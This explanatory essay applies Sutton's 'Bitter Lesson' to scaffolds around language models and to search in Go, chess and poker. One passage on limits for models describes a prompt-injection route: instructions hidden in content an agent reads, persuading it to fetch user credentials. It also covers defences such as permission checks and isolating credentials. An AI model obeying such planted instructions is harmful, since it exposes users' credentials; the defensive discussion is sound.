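# Inference-time search and planning loops under the bitter lesson

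## What Sutton's essay says about search and learning

"The Bitter Lesson" is a short essay on the history of artificial intelligence that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published on his website on 13 March 2019. Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a reward signal. He claims that general methods that can use more and more computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He names two such methods, search and learning.

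People who build and fund AI products now use the title of Sutton's essay as a test of those products. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sonya Huang told Sutton that "the bitter lesson" may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings. Many of these products combine a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) with a lot of ordinary software around it. Some readers infer from the essay that all of the surrounding software will disappear as the models improve. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

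### The argument and its four cases

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) attributes his lesson ultimately to the exponential fall in the cost of computation, a generalised form of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years). In the 2026 interview he used a doubling time of 18 months. At that rate, a researcher has about 2.5 times as much computation after a two-year project and about a hundred times as much after ten years.

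Sutton argues that researchers mostly work as if the amount of available computation were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge of the problem would be one of the only ways to improve a system, and over a single project computation is nearly fixed. A chess programmer who adds a rule about pawn structure may see the program play better the same week. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps at first and that researchers enjoy adding it.

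Progress then flattens. Researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time for methods that scale, and they grow attached to the approach they have invested in. The hand-made knowledge also complicates a system, making it harder for general methods to use extra computation. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually somebody with a simpler method and far more computation overtakes the experts. The lesson is bitter because the experts wanted their own approach to win. Sutton's claim is about what researchers do in practice, and he says in the essay, and repeated in 2026, that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle.

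Sutton's first case is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with massive, deep search on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture the way people understand the game, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people do not play that way. Deep Blue still relied on some human knowledge, since people had hand-tuned the function it used to score positions, as Sutton (2001) noted in *Verification, The Key to AI*.

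Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game to reduce the need for search. Sutton judges that effort irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search effectively at scale. Learning was also important in Go, where programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is, whereas it had played little part in the 1997 chess program.

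In the 1970s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored a speech-recognition competition. Statistical systems that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge and even more on computation. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges, generalised cylinders or hand-designed image features, but neural networks that learn their own features have replaced all of these methods.

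Sutton's evidence is suggestive but thin. He gives no figures or references, he picked the cases himself, and he had a stake in the debate as an inventor of learning methods. The evidence for search is thinner still, since he uses speech and vision as examples of learning, and only the two board games, chess and Go, show search winning. Board games are also unusually easy for search because the rules fix exactly what each move leads to, so a program can try out a move without making it.

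### Why search stands beside learning

Search means using computation to generate and compare many candidate moves, plans or answers before choosing one. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and 30 replies to each, a program that looks at every move and reply scores 900 resulting positions, then picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's strongest reply. To look one move further, it must score 27,000. With more computation, the same program can look further ahead.

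Learning means using computation to change a system's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) based on data or experience. Sutton gave a chess example in *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When the program captures a piece, its estimate of the final outcome rises, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture, so the program starts the next game with changed parameters.

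Sutton groups search and learning together because both use computation to improve decisions without a person supplying the decisions. He told Patel that AI researchers used to call these methods "weak" because they use only general principles, and called methods that use human knowledge "strong". In his view the weak methods have "totally won". Search and learning also work together. A Go program cannot search to the end of most games, so it needs a way to judge the positions where it stops, which learning provides.

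Sutton's second lesson is about what designers should build. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries and building these into their systems. They should build only "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity. A system needs good approximations, "but the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". "Search" has a broader meaning here than in the chess example and covers any automatic process for finding something that works, including learning.

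This demand is stricter than the advice to use methods that scale. A hand-written planning rule can use any amount of computation and still fail to meet it, because a person discovered the rule. Sutton had long held this view. In a note dated 12 November 2001, he complained that AI had neglected its essential objective of handing over decision-making and organisation to the AI system itself, and insisted that "it matters how the system was made" (Sutton, 2001).

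### Terms for systems built on language models

Suppose a language model has to fix a software bug. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the part of a system that proposes actions or answers. Here the policy is the language model, which receives the bug report and some of the code and outputs a proposed fix. It may first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that leads up to the final answer.

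A verifier is anything that scores or accepts a candidate answer. For the repair, it is the project's test suite. For a mathematical proof it could be a proof checker, and for an open question perhaps a second model trained to grade answers. The effort needed to verify an answer varies enormously between tasks. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone with the answer key can trivially check a competition maths answer, whereas checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it.

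A scaffold, or harness, is the code, prompts and tools around a model that determine what it sees, when it runs and what happens to its output. In the example, the scaffold picks which files to show the model, runs the tests on the repair and pastes the error messages into the next prompt. Engineers write this code for different reasons. An elicitation scaffold is meant to improve the model's performance, for example by retrying after a failed test. An enforcement layer limits what the model may do, whatever the effect on performance. For example, a permission check can block the model from deleting files outside the project.

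When the model receives the error messages and revises its repair, the system is running a planning loop, a cycle in which a system proposes steps, predicts or observes their results, and revises its plan. The loop uses inference-time compute (or test-time compute), the computation spent while a trained model works on a task. Ten attempts of equal length use about ten times as much compute as one, and none of them changes the model's parameters. Roughly, then, generating and comparing repairs is what Sutton calls search, and the training that produced the model is what he calls learning.

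### What Sutton left open

The 2019 essay does not mention language models or scaffolds around them. Anyone who applies the lesson to a scaffold is extending it, and has to decide which parts count as search and which as built-in human knowledge. The repair loop above has some of both, because the retries use computation and the rule for choosing which files to show the model may be a programmer's hunch.

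Sutton also gives no formal definition of "general". He describes general methods as those that continue to scale even when the available computation becomes very great. He approves of modern vision networks for using only convolution (the same small filter applied across the whole image) and certain invariances. Yet researchers built those in, and an invariance is a kind of symmetry, which is on his list of things not to build in. Evidently he accepts some built-in structure, but he gives no rule for how much. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches that rely on computation have historically beaten those that rely on human knowledge.

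The essay is also vague about the time scale. Sutton writes that massively more computation becomes available over a "slightly longer time than a typical research project", but the change reached Go twenty years after chess, and in language processing it took decades. A hand-built system that still beats its rivals after three years therefore does not refute the lesson, and an engineer cannot use the lesson to decide when to discard that system. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

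### Planning and language models in Sutton's later statements

Six years after the essay, Sutton returned to planning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, his former student and a leading researcher on DeepMind's Go programs. The paper argues that AI systems must learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, because human data is nearly exhausted as a source of improvement in fields such as mathematics and coding. Silver and Sutton accept that a language model can in principle carry out any algorithm by adding text to its own context. But they doubt that human language is the best medium for this, and they expect a model trained on human reasoning to inherit human mistakes. For example, a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, and one from 300 years ago by Newtonian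 mechanics. They point out that people moved past each of these views by testing it against the world.

One remedy they propose is a world model, which predicts the consequences of the system's actions, including reward. A health assistant, for example, could predict how a user's sleep or heart rate would change after it recommended a local gym. The system can then use these predictions to apply "scalable planning methods", and Silver and Sutton suggest that language models could help with the planning by selecting actions or simulating their consequences. They also credit AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, with "potentially unlimited" scalability in thinking time as well as in network size and experience. This strong claim about search again rests on games with known rules.

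Sutton told Patel that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation but also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton conceded that this is possible in principle, but said that in every earlier case people became locked into the human-knowledge approach. When Patel raised the gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is more like standard planning because its consequences can be computed, while a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the empirical world.

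Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, in July 2026 to start his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In the interview with Sequoia Capital that year, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they allowed enormous scaling but are eventually held back by the finite supply of human text. He added that the lesson does not exclude "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. He said the big ability missing from the field is learning a model of the world and then planning with it, and suggested that there were no instances of it at all. That claim is too strong, since Silver and Sutton had themselves cited MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned a model of Atari games, Go, chess and shogi and planned with it. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, immediately narrowed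 the claim to systems that plan with abstractions they have discovered for themselves.

Sutton views language models more favorably when they have some way of testing their output. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real*, he lists Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, alongside AlphaGo and the theorem prover AlphaProof as systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery". Claude Code is a language model inside a scaffold that runs the code the model writes and returns the results to it.

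## Whether the lesson predicts that scaffolds will vanish

Many engineers cite Sutton's essay when they predict that scaffolds like the one around Claude Code are temporary. Since 2023 they have deleted much of the software they built around language models, usually because a newer model worked without it, so they have good reason for the prediction. It is less clear that the bitter lesson explains those deletions, or that everything else around the model will be deleted too.

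### The engineers' case

In June 2025 Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, said in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that "the ideal harness is no harness". A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Brown recalled that before these models existed, developers put a lot of work into systems that repeatedly called GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such training, to get it to reason. Reasoning models could then do this when given only the question, and in many ways the extra systems made results worse. Brown expected the scaffolds that people were building on reasoning models to become unnecessary too, along with routers, the programs that decide which model handles a request. He accepted that a scaffold is worth having today if it improves a product, but advised developers not to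 spend six months on something that the next model might make obsolete.

Lee (2026) makes this case in the most detail in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*. In 2023 models could take in only a little text at a time, so engineers built pipelines that cut documents into chunks and picked which ones to show the model. In 2024 models called tools unreliably, so engineers fixed the order of the steps in code. By early 2025 models could call tools in a loop and decide when to plan and when to stop.

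One of Lee's examples is a research assistant that the engineer Lance Martin built. The first version split a report into sections and had parallel workers research and write one each. Martin later rebuilt it around agents that could call tools, but he kept the parallel writing, and the sections did not fit together. The system improved when he moved all the writing into one final step. Lee concludes that the next generation of models will absorb almost all harness code, and that teams should plan to throw away each harness after about 90 days.

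Ethan Mollick, a management scholar, gradually came to a similar view. In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (One Useful Thing, 2025), he compared Manus, an agent with hundreds of lines of instructions written by its makers, with ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had trained on the quality of its final results. Both drew a chart of chess ratings, but only ChatGPT agent produced a working Excel version. One task proves little, and Mollick said he did not know which agent was better. But he expected ChatGPT agent to improve faster, because it needed only more chips and examples, while Manus needed more careful work by hand.

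In October 2026, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that he had been wrong to still believe that people would have to design how groups of agents work together. The previous month, OpenAI had announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, though formal acceptance was still pending when he wrote. Thousands of agents had worked on it, exchanging about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and redirected them once. The agents organised most of the remaining work themselves, which Mollick calls "the Bitter Lesson applied to the org chart".

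Some of the people making this case have a commercial interest in it. Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team describing his product as the thinnest possible wrapper over the model. It then remarks that companies favour whichever they sell, the model or the harness. Brown and Cherny both work for model companies. Their commercial interest is a reason to examine the argument itself, which none of its advocates sets out in full.

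### From human knowledge to everything outside the model

Written as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Methods that rely on built-in human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computation.
2. A scaffold is built-in human knowledge, because an engineer decided how the model should go about the task.
3. The extra computation goes into the model.
4. Therefore every scaffold eventually loses to a model without one.

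Premise 1 is close to what Rogers calls the "soft" reading of the lesson, an observation about which approaches have won so far. Even if it holds for language models too, the argument still needs Premise 2 to cover every scaffold, and it doesn't. Premise 2 fits Martin's parallel sections and the instructions inside Manus, but not a program that samples a hundred repairs to a bug from a model and runs the project's tests on each one. That program assumes almost nothing about how to repair software and relies on search, which Sutton expects to win.

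Other scaffold code makes no assumptions about the task. Raykar, in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, observes that better training will not provide retries or reliable execution. A smarter model still needs code to reconnect it when the network drops.

Premise 3 also has a gap, which Mollick's best example shows. The Navier–Stokes run spent an enormous amount of computation on messages between agents, outside any single model's chain of thought. The agents were still organised, although people designed little of that organisation. The swarm therefore supports the prediction that people will stop designing scaffolds by hand, but not the prediction that there will be no scaffolds. Lee gives a smaller example of the same thing, a harness of about 600 lines for controlling a web browser. If the function for uploading a file is missing, the agent writes it and carries on, so the engineer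 has less to do but the scaffold remains.

Rogers's "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, doesn't specify where the scale has to be, and running ten thousand agents is also a form of scale. The reading therefore doesn't imply that scaffolds will vanish, although it looks more promising for that argument. Rogers also doubts that many language researchers seriously hold this reading.

Rogers also gives a reason to doubt that the boundary between model and scaffold separates computation from human knowledge. Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, which leaves what she calls a loophole for the knowledge in its training data. A chess program can generate its own games, but a language model learns from text that people wrote. Developers now select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, which Rogers compares to the old practice of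 writing hundreds of language patterns by hand. So a planning routine that moves from a prompt into a model's parameters may still be human knowledge, learned from people's worked examples.

Sutton's stricter demand is that designers build in only methods of discovery. He explicitly allows "meta-methods", and generating candidate repairs and testing them is plausibly one. A defender of the argument that scaffolds will vanish could object that a person invented this loop, but people also invented the algorithms that train neural networks, and the same objection would rule those out. The demand does support a fair complaint about a loop with seven hand-picked stages.

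### Zhang's opposite forecast

Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, predicts that the language models people use in the near future will be what engineers now call scaffolds. He does not reject scaling, and thinks focusing on the bare neural network was right for most of the years after 2017. But he thinks the networks have since become so good that people underuse them, so finding better ways to call a network should help more than it used to. His own example is Recursive Language Models, a general-purpose scaffold in which a model works inside a programming session and can call itself.

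Part of Zhang's forecast rests on an older definition of a language model as any probabilistic function from text to text, which includes a neural network with a program around it. This definition does little to settle whether scaffolds will vanish, because a scaffold sold with its network under one model name still exists, even if the customer can't see it. The claim that networks are underused is more substantive, but Zhang, who is promoting a scaffold of his own, gives no measurements for it in the essay and calls it a bet. He does show that someone can take scaling entirely seriously and still expect more scaffolding.

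### Whether Noam Brown changed his mind

Brown's later statements sound surprisingly close to Zhang's. In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture at Stanford, he listed how long OpenAI's systems had worked on a problem: o1 for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. The next entry was "Today, scaffolds operate over days/weeks". He closed with Sutton's sentence about search and learning. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a conference talk from the same year, he named scaffolds, longer chains of thought and multi-agent methods as ways to get more performance from more inference.

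Most of the apparent reversal comes from two uses of the word "scaffold". In 2025 Brown was attacking scaffolds that make up for a skill the model lacks. For example, he had opposed testing OpenAI's models on Pokémon with a specially built harness, and preferred to let o3 do badly without one and then improve the model. In 2026 he was talking about scaffolds that keep a capable model working for longer. He already wanted long runs in 2025, when he told Latent Space that his team hoped to get models thinking for hours or days and to have many agents cooperate. He also had no objection to a tool that lets a model check whether a chess move is legal.

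In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown said that long runs have only recently become worthwhile. No scaffold could have got a week of useful work out of GPT-3, but a well-scaffolded GPT-5.5 can keep improving its results on some benchmarks for weeks.

His preference for light scaffolds has not changed much either. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, he said that existing models could probably write a thought-provoking novel with the right scaffold. But before calling this artificial general intelligence, he would want "a pretty light scaffold, if anything". He also warned on No Priors that it is easy to run a model five times, keep the best response and report a higher score. The advantage goes away once one accounts for the extra compute.

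In 2025 Brown predicted that reasoning models would replace the scaffolds on top of them, but a year later he credited scaffolds with the longest runs. The prediction has not failed, because he gave no date, and some future model may do alone what takes a scaffolded model a week today. Still, as models improved that year, scaffolded runs got longer, which is not what one would expect from the claim that "the ideal harness is no harness".

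### A test for one component at a time

A scaffold has several parts, so it makes more sense to ask whether each part will vanish than whether the whole scaffold will. The two most useful questions are whether a part's benefit grows with compute and whether that benefit survives a stronger model. Sutton's account of general methods suggests the first. Lee proposes going through a harness piece by piece and asking what happens if the model gets meaningfully smarter next quarter, which amounts to the second.

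"Benefit" needs a definition. For a model *m* and a compute budget *c*, let it be the success rate with the component minus the success rate without it:

B(m, c) = S_with(m, c) − S_without(m, c)

Both success rates must use the same total budget, or the test will reward Brown's best-of-five trick. A component passes if B rises as *c* rises and stays above zero when a stronger model replaces *m*. The tasks must be hard enough that the stronger model sometimes fails, because otherwise every component will look useless. The result holds only for the models and tasks tested, since Gundlach, Zachary Brown and colleagues found that the same scaffold can help some models and hinder others.

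Suppose a fixed step-by-step prompt tells the model to list the relevant files, write a plan, make the edit and run the tests. Once the model has done these four things, it has no way to use more compute. A stronger model can also choose its own steps, and may choose better ones. Raykar reports that the standing instructions in OpenAI's programming tool Codex shrank from about 300 lines to about 100 with the arrival of GPT-5 Codex. This is what one would expect if such instructions fail both parts of the test, though the length of a prompt doesn't measure performance.

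Raykar describes programmers who keep folders of instructions for roles such as planner, story writer and code reviewer. Such a workflow can use more compute, since one can always add agents or rounds. Whether the extra compute improves the results depends on what each role contributes.

An engineer at Anthropic examined this in March 2026 using a harness for building whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code in "sprints" of one feature each, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and reported bugs. The engineer first cut the harness back radically but could not match its earlier performance, so he began removing one component at a time. With the newer model Opus 4.6, he could remove the sprints. He kept the planner because the generator attempted less without it. He also kept the evaluator because the generator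 still left some features unfinished, though the evaluator now helped only on parts of the work near the limit of what the model could do alone.

So the fixed schedule failed the test and the separate check passed, at least on hard tasks. That pass is provisional because the full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent in the engineer's original comparison. A fair test would have given the single agent the same budget.

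**Sampling with a test suite.** Suppose each attempt to repair a bug has a 5% chance of working, the attempts are independent, and the tests accept only correct repairs. The chance that at least one of N attempts works is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. If a stronger model succeeds on 20% of attempts, its chance of a repair in ten attempts is 89%. Sampling ten times therefore adds 35 percentage points for the weaker model and 69 for the stronger one. For a model that succeeds on 95% of attempts, sampling can add at most five points.

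Compared with a single attempt, sampling passes both parts of the test on hard problems. Real attempts are less independent and real tests less reliable, so actual gains will be smaller. Sampling also does less well when the alternative gets the same compute budget. Brown notes that sampling in parallel saves time but uses compute less efficiently than one long chain of thought. The gains also depend heavily on the test suite. According to Brown's lecture, a system that has no tests and simply returns the most common answer stops improving at fewer than 100 samples.

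The test suite contains human knowledge in the sense that people usually write it. But it specifies what counts as a good repair and leaves the model to find one, whereas the step-by-step prompt specifies how to look.

### Limits on what a model may do

A permission check fails this test completely. More compute does not make the check more useful, and a stronger model will at best complete as many tasks with it as without it. This is not a reason to remove the check, because the test and the bitter lesson are both about performance, and the owner of an enforcement layer has already accepted some loss of performance in return for control over what the model does.

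Stronger models can even call for stricter enforcement. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that originally ran Claude's code in the same container (an isolated computing environment) as the user's credentials. An attacker could hide instructions in something Claude read and only had to persuade it to look up those credentials. Anthropic could have issued credentials with narrower powers, but that would have assumed that Claude could not do much with limited access, and Claude was getting smarter. The engineers instead moved the credentials to where the generated code cannot reach them. In the same post, they report removing a different part of the system, an elicitation component, because a newer model no longer needed it.

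Lee is confident that harnesses will dissolve, but he wants a deployed harness to be narrow, with a list of permitted tools, approval for risky actions and a kill switch. He also argues that outside restrictions do not scale, because engineers write a rule once while models keep improving, and a capable agent will eventually find a case that the rule gets wrong. He would rather penalise bad behaviour in training, so that the model learns not to attempt it. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but a weaker one for removing them. Training makes an action less likely, while keeping credentials out of the model's reach blocks a particular route to misuse even if the training has failed. McAteer (2026) writes in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that "a model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions", and makes them an exception to the expectation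 that models will absorb nearly everything else.

The same code can be part of an elicitation scaffold and also act as an enforcement layer. For example, a company might use a test suite to help a system choose among ten repairs, and also refuse to release any code that fails those tests. A stronger model may make the suite unnecessary for choosing repairs, but an engineer who then deletes it also removes the company's release check.

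### Where a deleted loop goes

When engineers delete a loop, the work it did may no longer be needed, or the model may now do that work itself. Anthropic's context resets are an example of the first case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers had the harness clear the context and start a fresh agent with notes from the old one. Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, so the resets were no longer needed.

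Reasoning models replaced the chains of GPT-4o calls that Brown described. They still spend inference-time compute working through a problem, but they do it in their own chain of thought rather than in an outside loop. The loss of the scaffold was therefore not a defeat for search.

Some loops also grow. In compaction, a model summarises its earlier work to make room for more. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models are probably better at searching anyway, so compaction cannot explain the whole rise, but Anthropic says that Opus 4.5, unlike Sonnet 4.5, did benefit from a larger budget.

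Arithmetic from McAteer helps explain why a better model can justify a longer loop. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the same task 82% of the time, and it completes a 100-step task about as often as the weaker model completes a 20-step one.

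## Tree search guided by a learned evaluator

Researchers can measure whether search still helps once a model gets stronger much more easily in games than in software. The rules stay fixed, a rating system puts all players on one scale, and researchers can switch off the search to see how well the program plays without it. They have done this in Go, chess, poker and the board game Hex, and in most of these comparisons search still added a lot of strength to programs that were already good.

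### Lookahead and alpha-beta pruning

A program that looks ahead builds a tree of positions. The current position is the root, each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. The program then works in four steps:

1. It expands moves and replies down to some depth, where it has to stop. The positions at the bottom are the leaves.
2. It evaluates each leaf with a value function.
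3. It backs the values up towards the root. Where the opponent is to move, it keeps the value that is worst for itself, and where it is to move, it keeps the best.
4. It chooses the move at the root with the highest backed-up value.

Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. After A, the replies leave the program with a 60% or a 40% chance of winning. After B, the chance is 90% or 20%. A competent opponent will pick the 40% reply to A and the 20% reply to B, so the program plays A, even though B leads to the best leaf in the tree.

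Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer while evaluating fewer positions. If the program already knows that A is worth 40%, and the first reply to B that it examines leaves it with 20%, then B cannot be worth more than 20% and the program skips the other reply. The saving depends heavily on the order in which the program examines moves, so a good guess about which move is best avoids a lot of computation. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a tree that covers two moves by each side has 810,000 leaves. If the program always examines the best move first, alpha-beta evaluates only 1,799 of them.

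Deep Blue, Sutton's chess example, used alpha-beta search. The method worked badly in Go, where the board has 361 points and nobody managed to write a reliable value function by hand.

### Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo Zero

Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree one leaf at a time and spends most of its effort on the moves that look best so far. It is named for the randomness in its early versions, which judged a leaf by playing the game out to the end with fast, partly random moves. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined these playouts with neural networks that had learned partly from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used neither playouts nor human games.

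Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network with two outputs. For any position it gives a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value function). The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the root and, at every position s already in the tree, follows the move a that maximises

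Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network gives to move a before any search.
- N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried a from s, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s.
- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that the search has evaluated after playing a, from the point of view of the player to move. It is 0 for an untried move.
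- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has seldom tried.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and has the network evaluate it once. It then goes back along the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average.

Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 1. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before the first visit all the scores are 0, so let the program break the tie by taking the move with the highest prior. With some invented values from the network, the first five visits go like this:

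| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value found | New average for that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The network initially rates A highest. On the second visit, the search goes one move deeper and finds a strong reply for the opponent, and A's average drops below zero. B then has the highest score and keeps it. C has had no visits, but its score rises each time the search tries another move, so the search will eventually visit it.

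At full strength, AlphaGo Zero then plays the move with the most visits, here B. This is safer than choosing the move with the highest average value, because a move tried only once may have a high average due to a single bad evaluation. The search also needs no separate rule for the opponent's best reply, because as visits concentrate on the strongest replies, the average moves towards the value that a full lookahead would back up.

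### Training the policy on search results

In the example, the network started with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search ended with 40% of its visits on A, 60% on B and none on C. These shares are usually a better guide to the right move than the network's own probabilities, so AlphaGo Zero used them as training targets. The program played against itself, searched at every move, and stored each position with the visit shares π and the final result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network's move probabilities p and its value v to reduce

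(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first part pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards the visit shares. This is distillation, because the network learns to produce at once what the search took many evaluations to find. The next search then begins with a higher prior on B and can spend its visits further down the tree. It finds better moves, and those become the targets for the next round.

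The loop can go wrong if the search never looks at a good move. In the example, C would get a target of zero even though nothing had shown it to be bad. Silver and colleagues therefore mixed random noise into the priors at the root, giving it a quarter of the weight, so that the search might try any move. A new network also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network before it could generate training games.

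AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in self-play, which took about 0.4 seconds. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professional players' moves better, but the self-trained player overtook it within the first 24 hours. DeepMind's AlphaZero later used nearly the same method for chess and shogi.

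### Playing strength with and without search

For the final tests, Silver and colleagues trained a larger network for 40 days. With five seconds of search per move, it reached a rating of 5,185. The same network reached 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. If the scale holds for a gap this large, the network without search would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the network with search, though playing enough games to check this is impractical.

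Learning had still taken over much of what search used to do. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 with a search distributed over 176 graphics processors. But adding search to this better network raised its rating by 2,130 points.

This may exaggerate the value of search, since the designers built the network to work inside one. Chess gives a second comparison, with two networks of different strength. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, rated AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it, in the same tournament:

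| Program | Most probable move | Best value after one move | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In the middle column, the program tries each legal move and picks the one leading to the position with the best value. Compared with this method, 400 simulations added 478 points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela. Leela's network was over 400 points stronger by the same measure, so a much better network reduced the benefit of search only slightly. The comparison does not hold compute equal, because 400 simulations use far more compute than scoring about 30 moves.

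### Planning in poker

Poker programs also improved greatly when they began to search during play, but hidden cards make the search harder. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game that researchers use as a benchmark, has about 10^161 decision points. The usual approach was to group similar hands, allow only a few bet sizes, solve this smaller game in advance and look up the answers during play. According to *DeepStack*, a paper on a rival poker program, this squeezed the game down to around 10^14 situations. One such program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is a bet that one player must make at the start of each hand.)

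Claudico came from Tuomas Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University. Sandholm built its successor, Libratus, with his doctoral student Noam Brown, who later argued against harnesses while at OpenAI. Libratus also had a strategy computed in advance, which they called a blueprint, but from about halfway through a hand it computed a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand. If the opponent bet an unusual amount, such as $101, Libratus solved the remaining game again with that bet included, while earlier programs would have treated the bet as $100.

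In January 2017 Libratus beat four top professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, as The Gradient's *Libratus* reports. The match lasted 120,000 hands. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) calls Libratus's repeated solving during play the "key breakthrough". The two matches cannot show how much of the improvement came from search, though, because Libratus also had other changes, including a part that filled gaps in its blueprint.

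Brown and Sandholm's experiments in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) isolate the effect of search better. Their main measure is exploitability, how much a strategy loses to a perfect opponent compared with optimal play. In a shortened form of hold'em, a blueprint (a precomputed strategy) that sorted hands into 200 groups had an exploitability of 685 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Using 20,000 groups reduced this to 346. Adding real-time search to the 200-group blueprint reduced it to 113, so search helped more than making the blueprint a hundred times finer. Combining search with the finer blueprint reduced it to 71.

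Ordinary lookahead can fail badly in such games, and Brown and Sandholm show why with a coin-toss game. Player 1 sees how the coin lands and either sells it or plays on. If she plays on, Player 2 guesses the side. She loses a dollar if he is right and wins a dollar if he is wrong. Selling earns her 50 cents if the coin landed heads and loses her 50 cents if it landed tails. Player 2 should then guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%, because any other mix lets Player 1 profit by choosing when to sell. If the two payoffs for selling are swapped, he should guess heads 75% of the time. The part of the game where he guesses is the same in both cases, so he cannot find the right strategy by searching that part alone.

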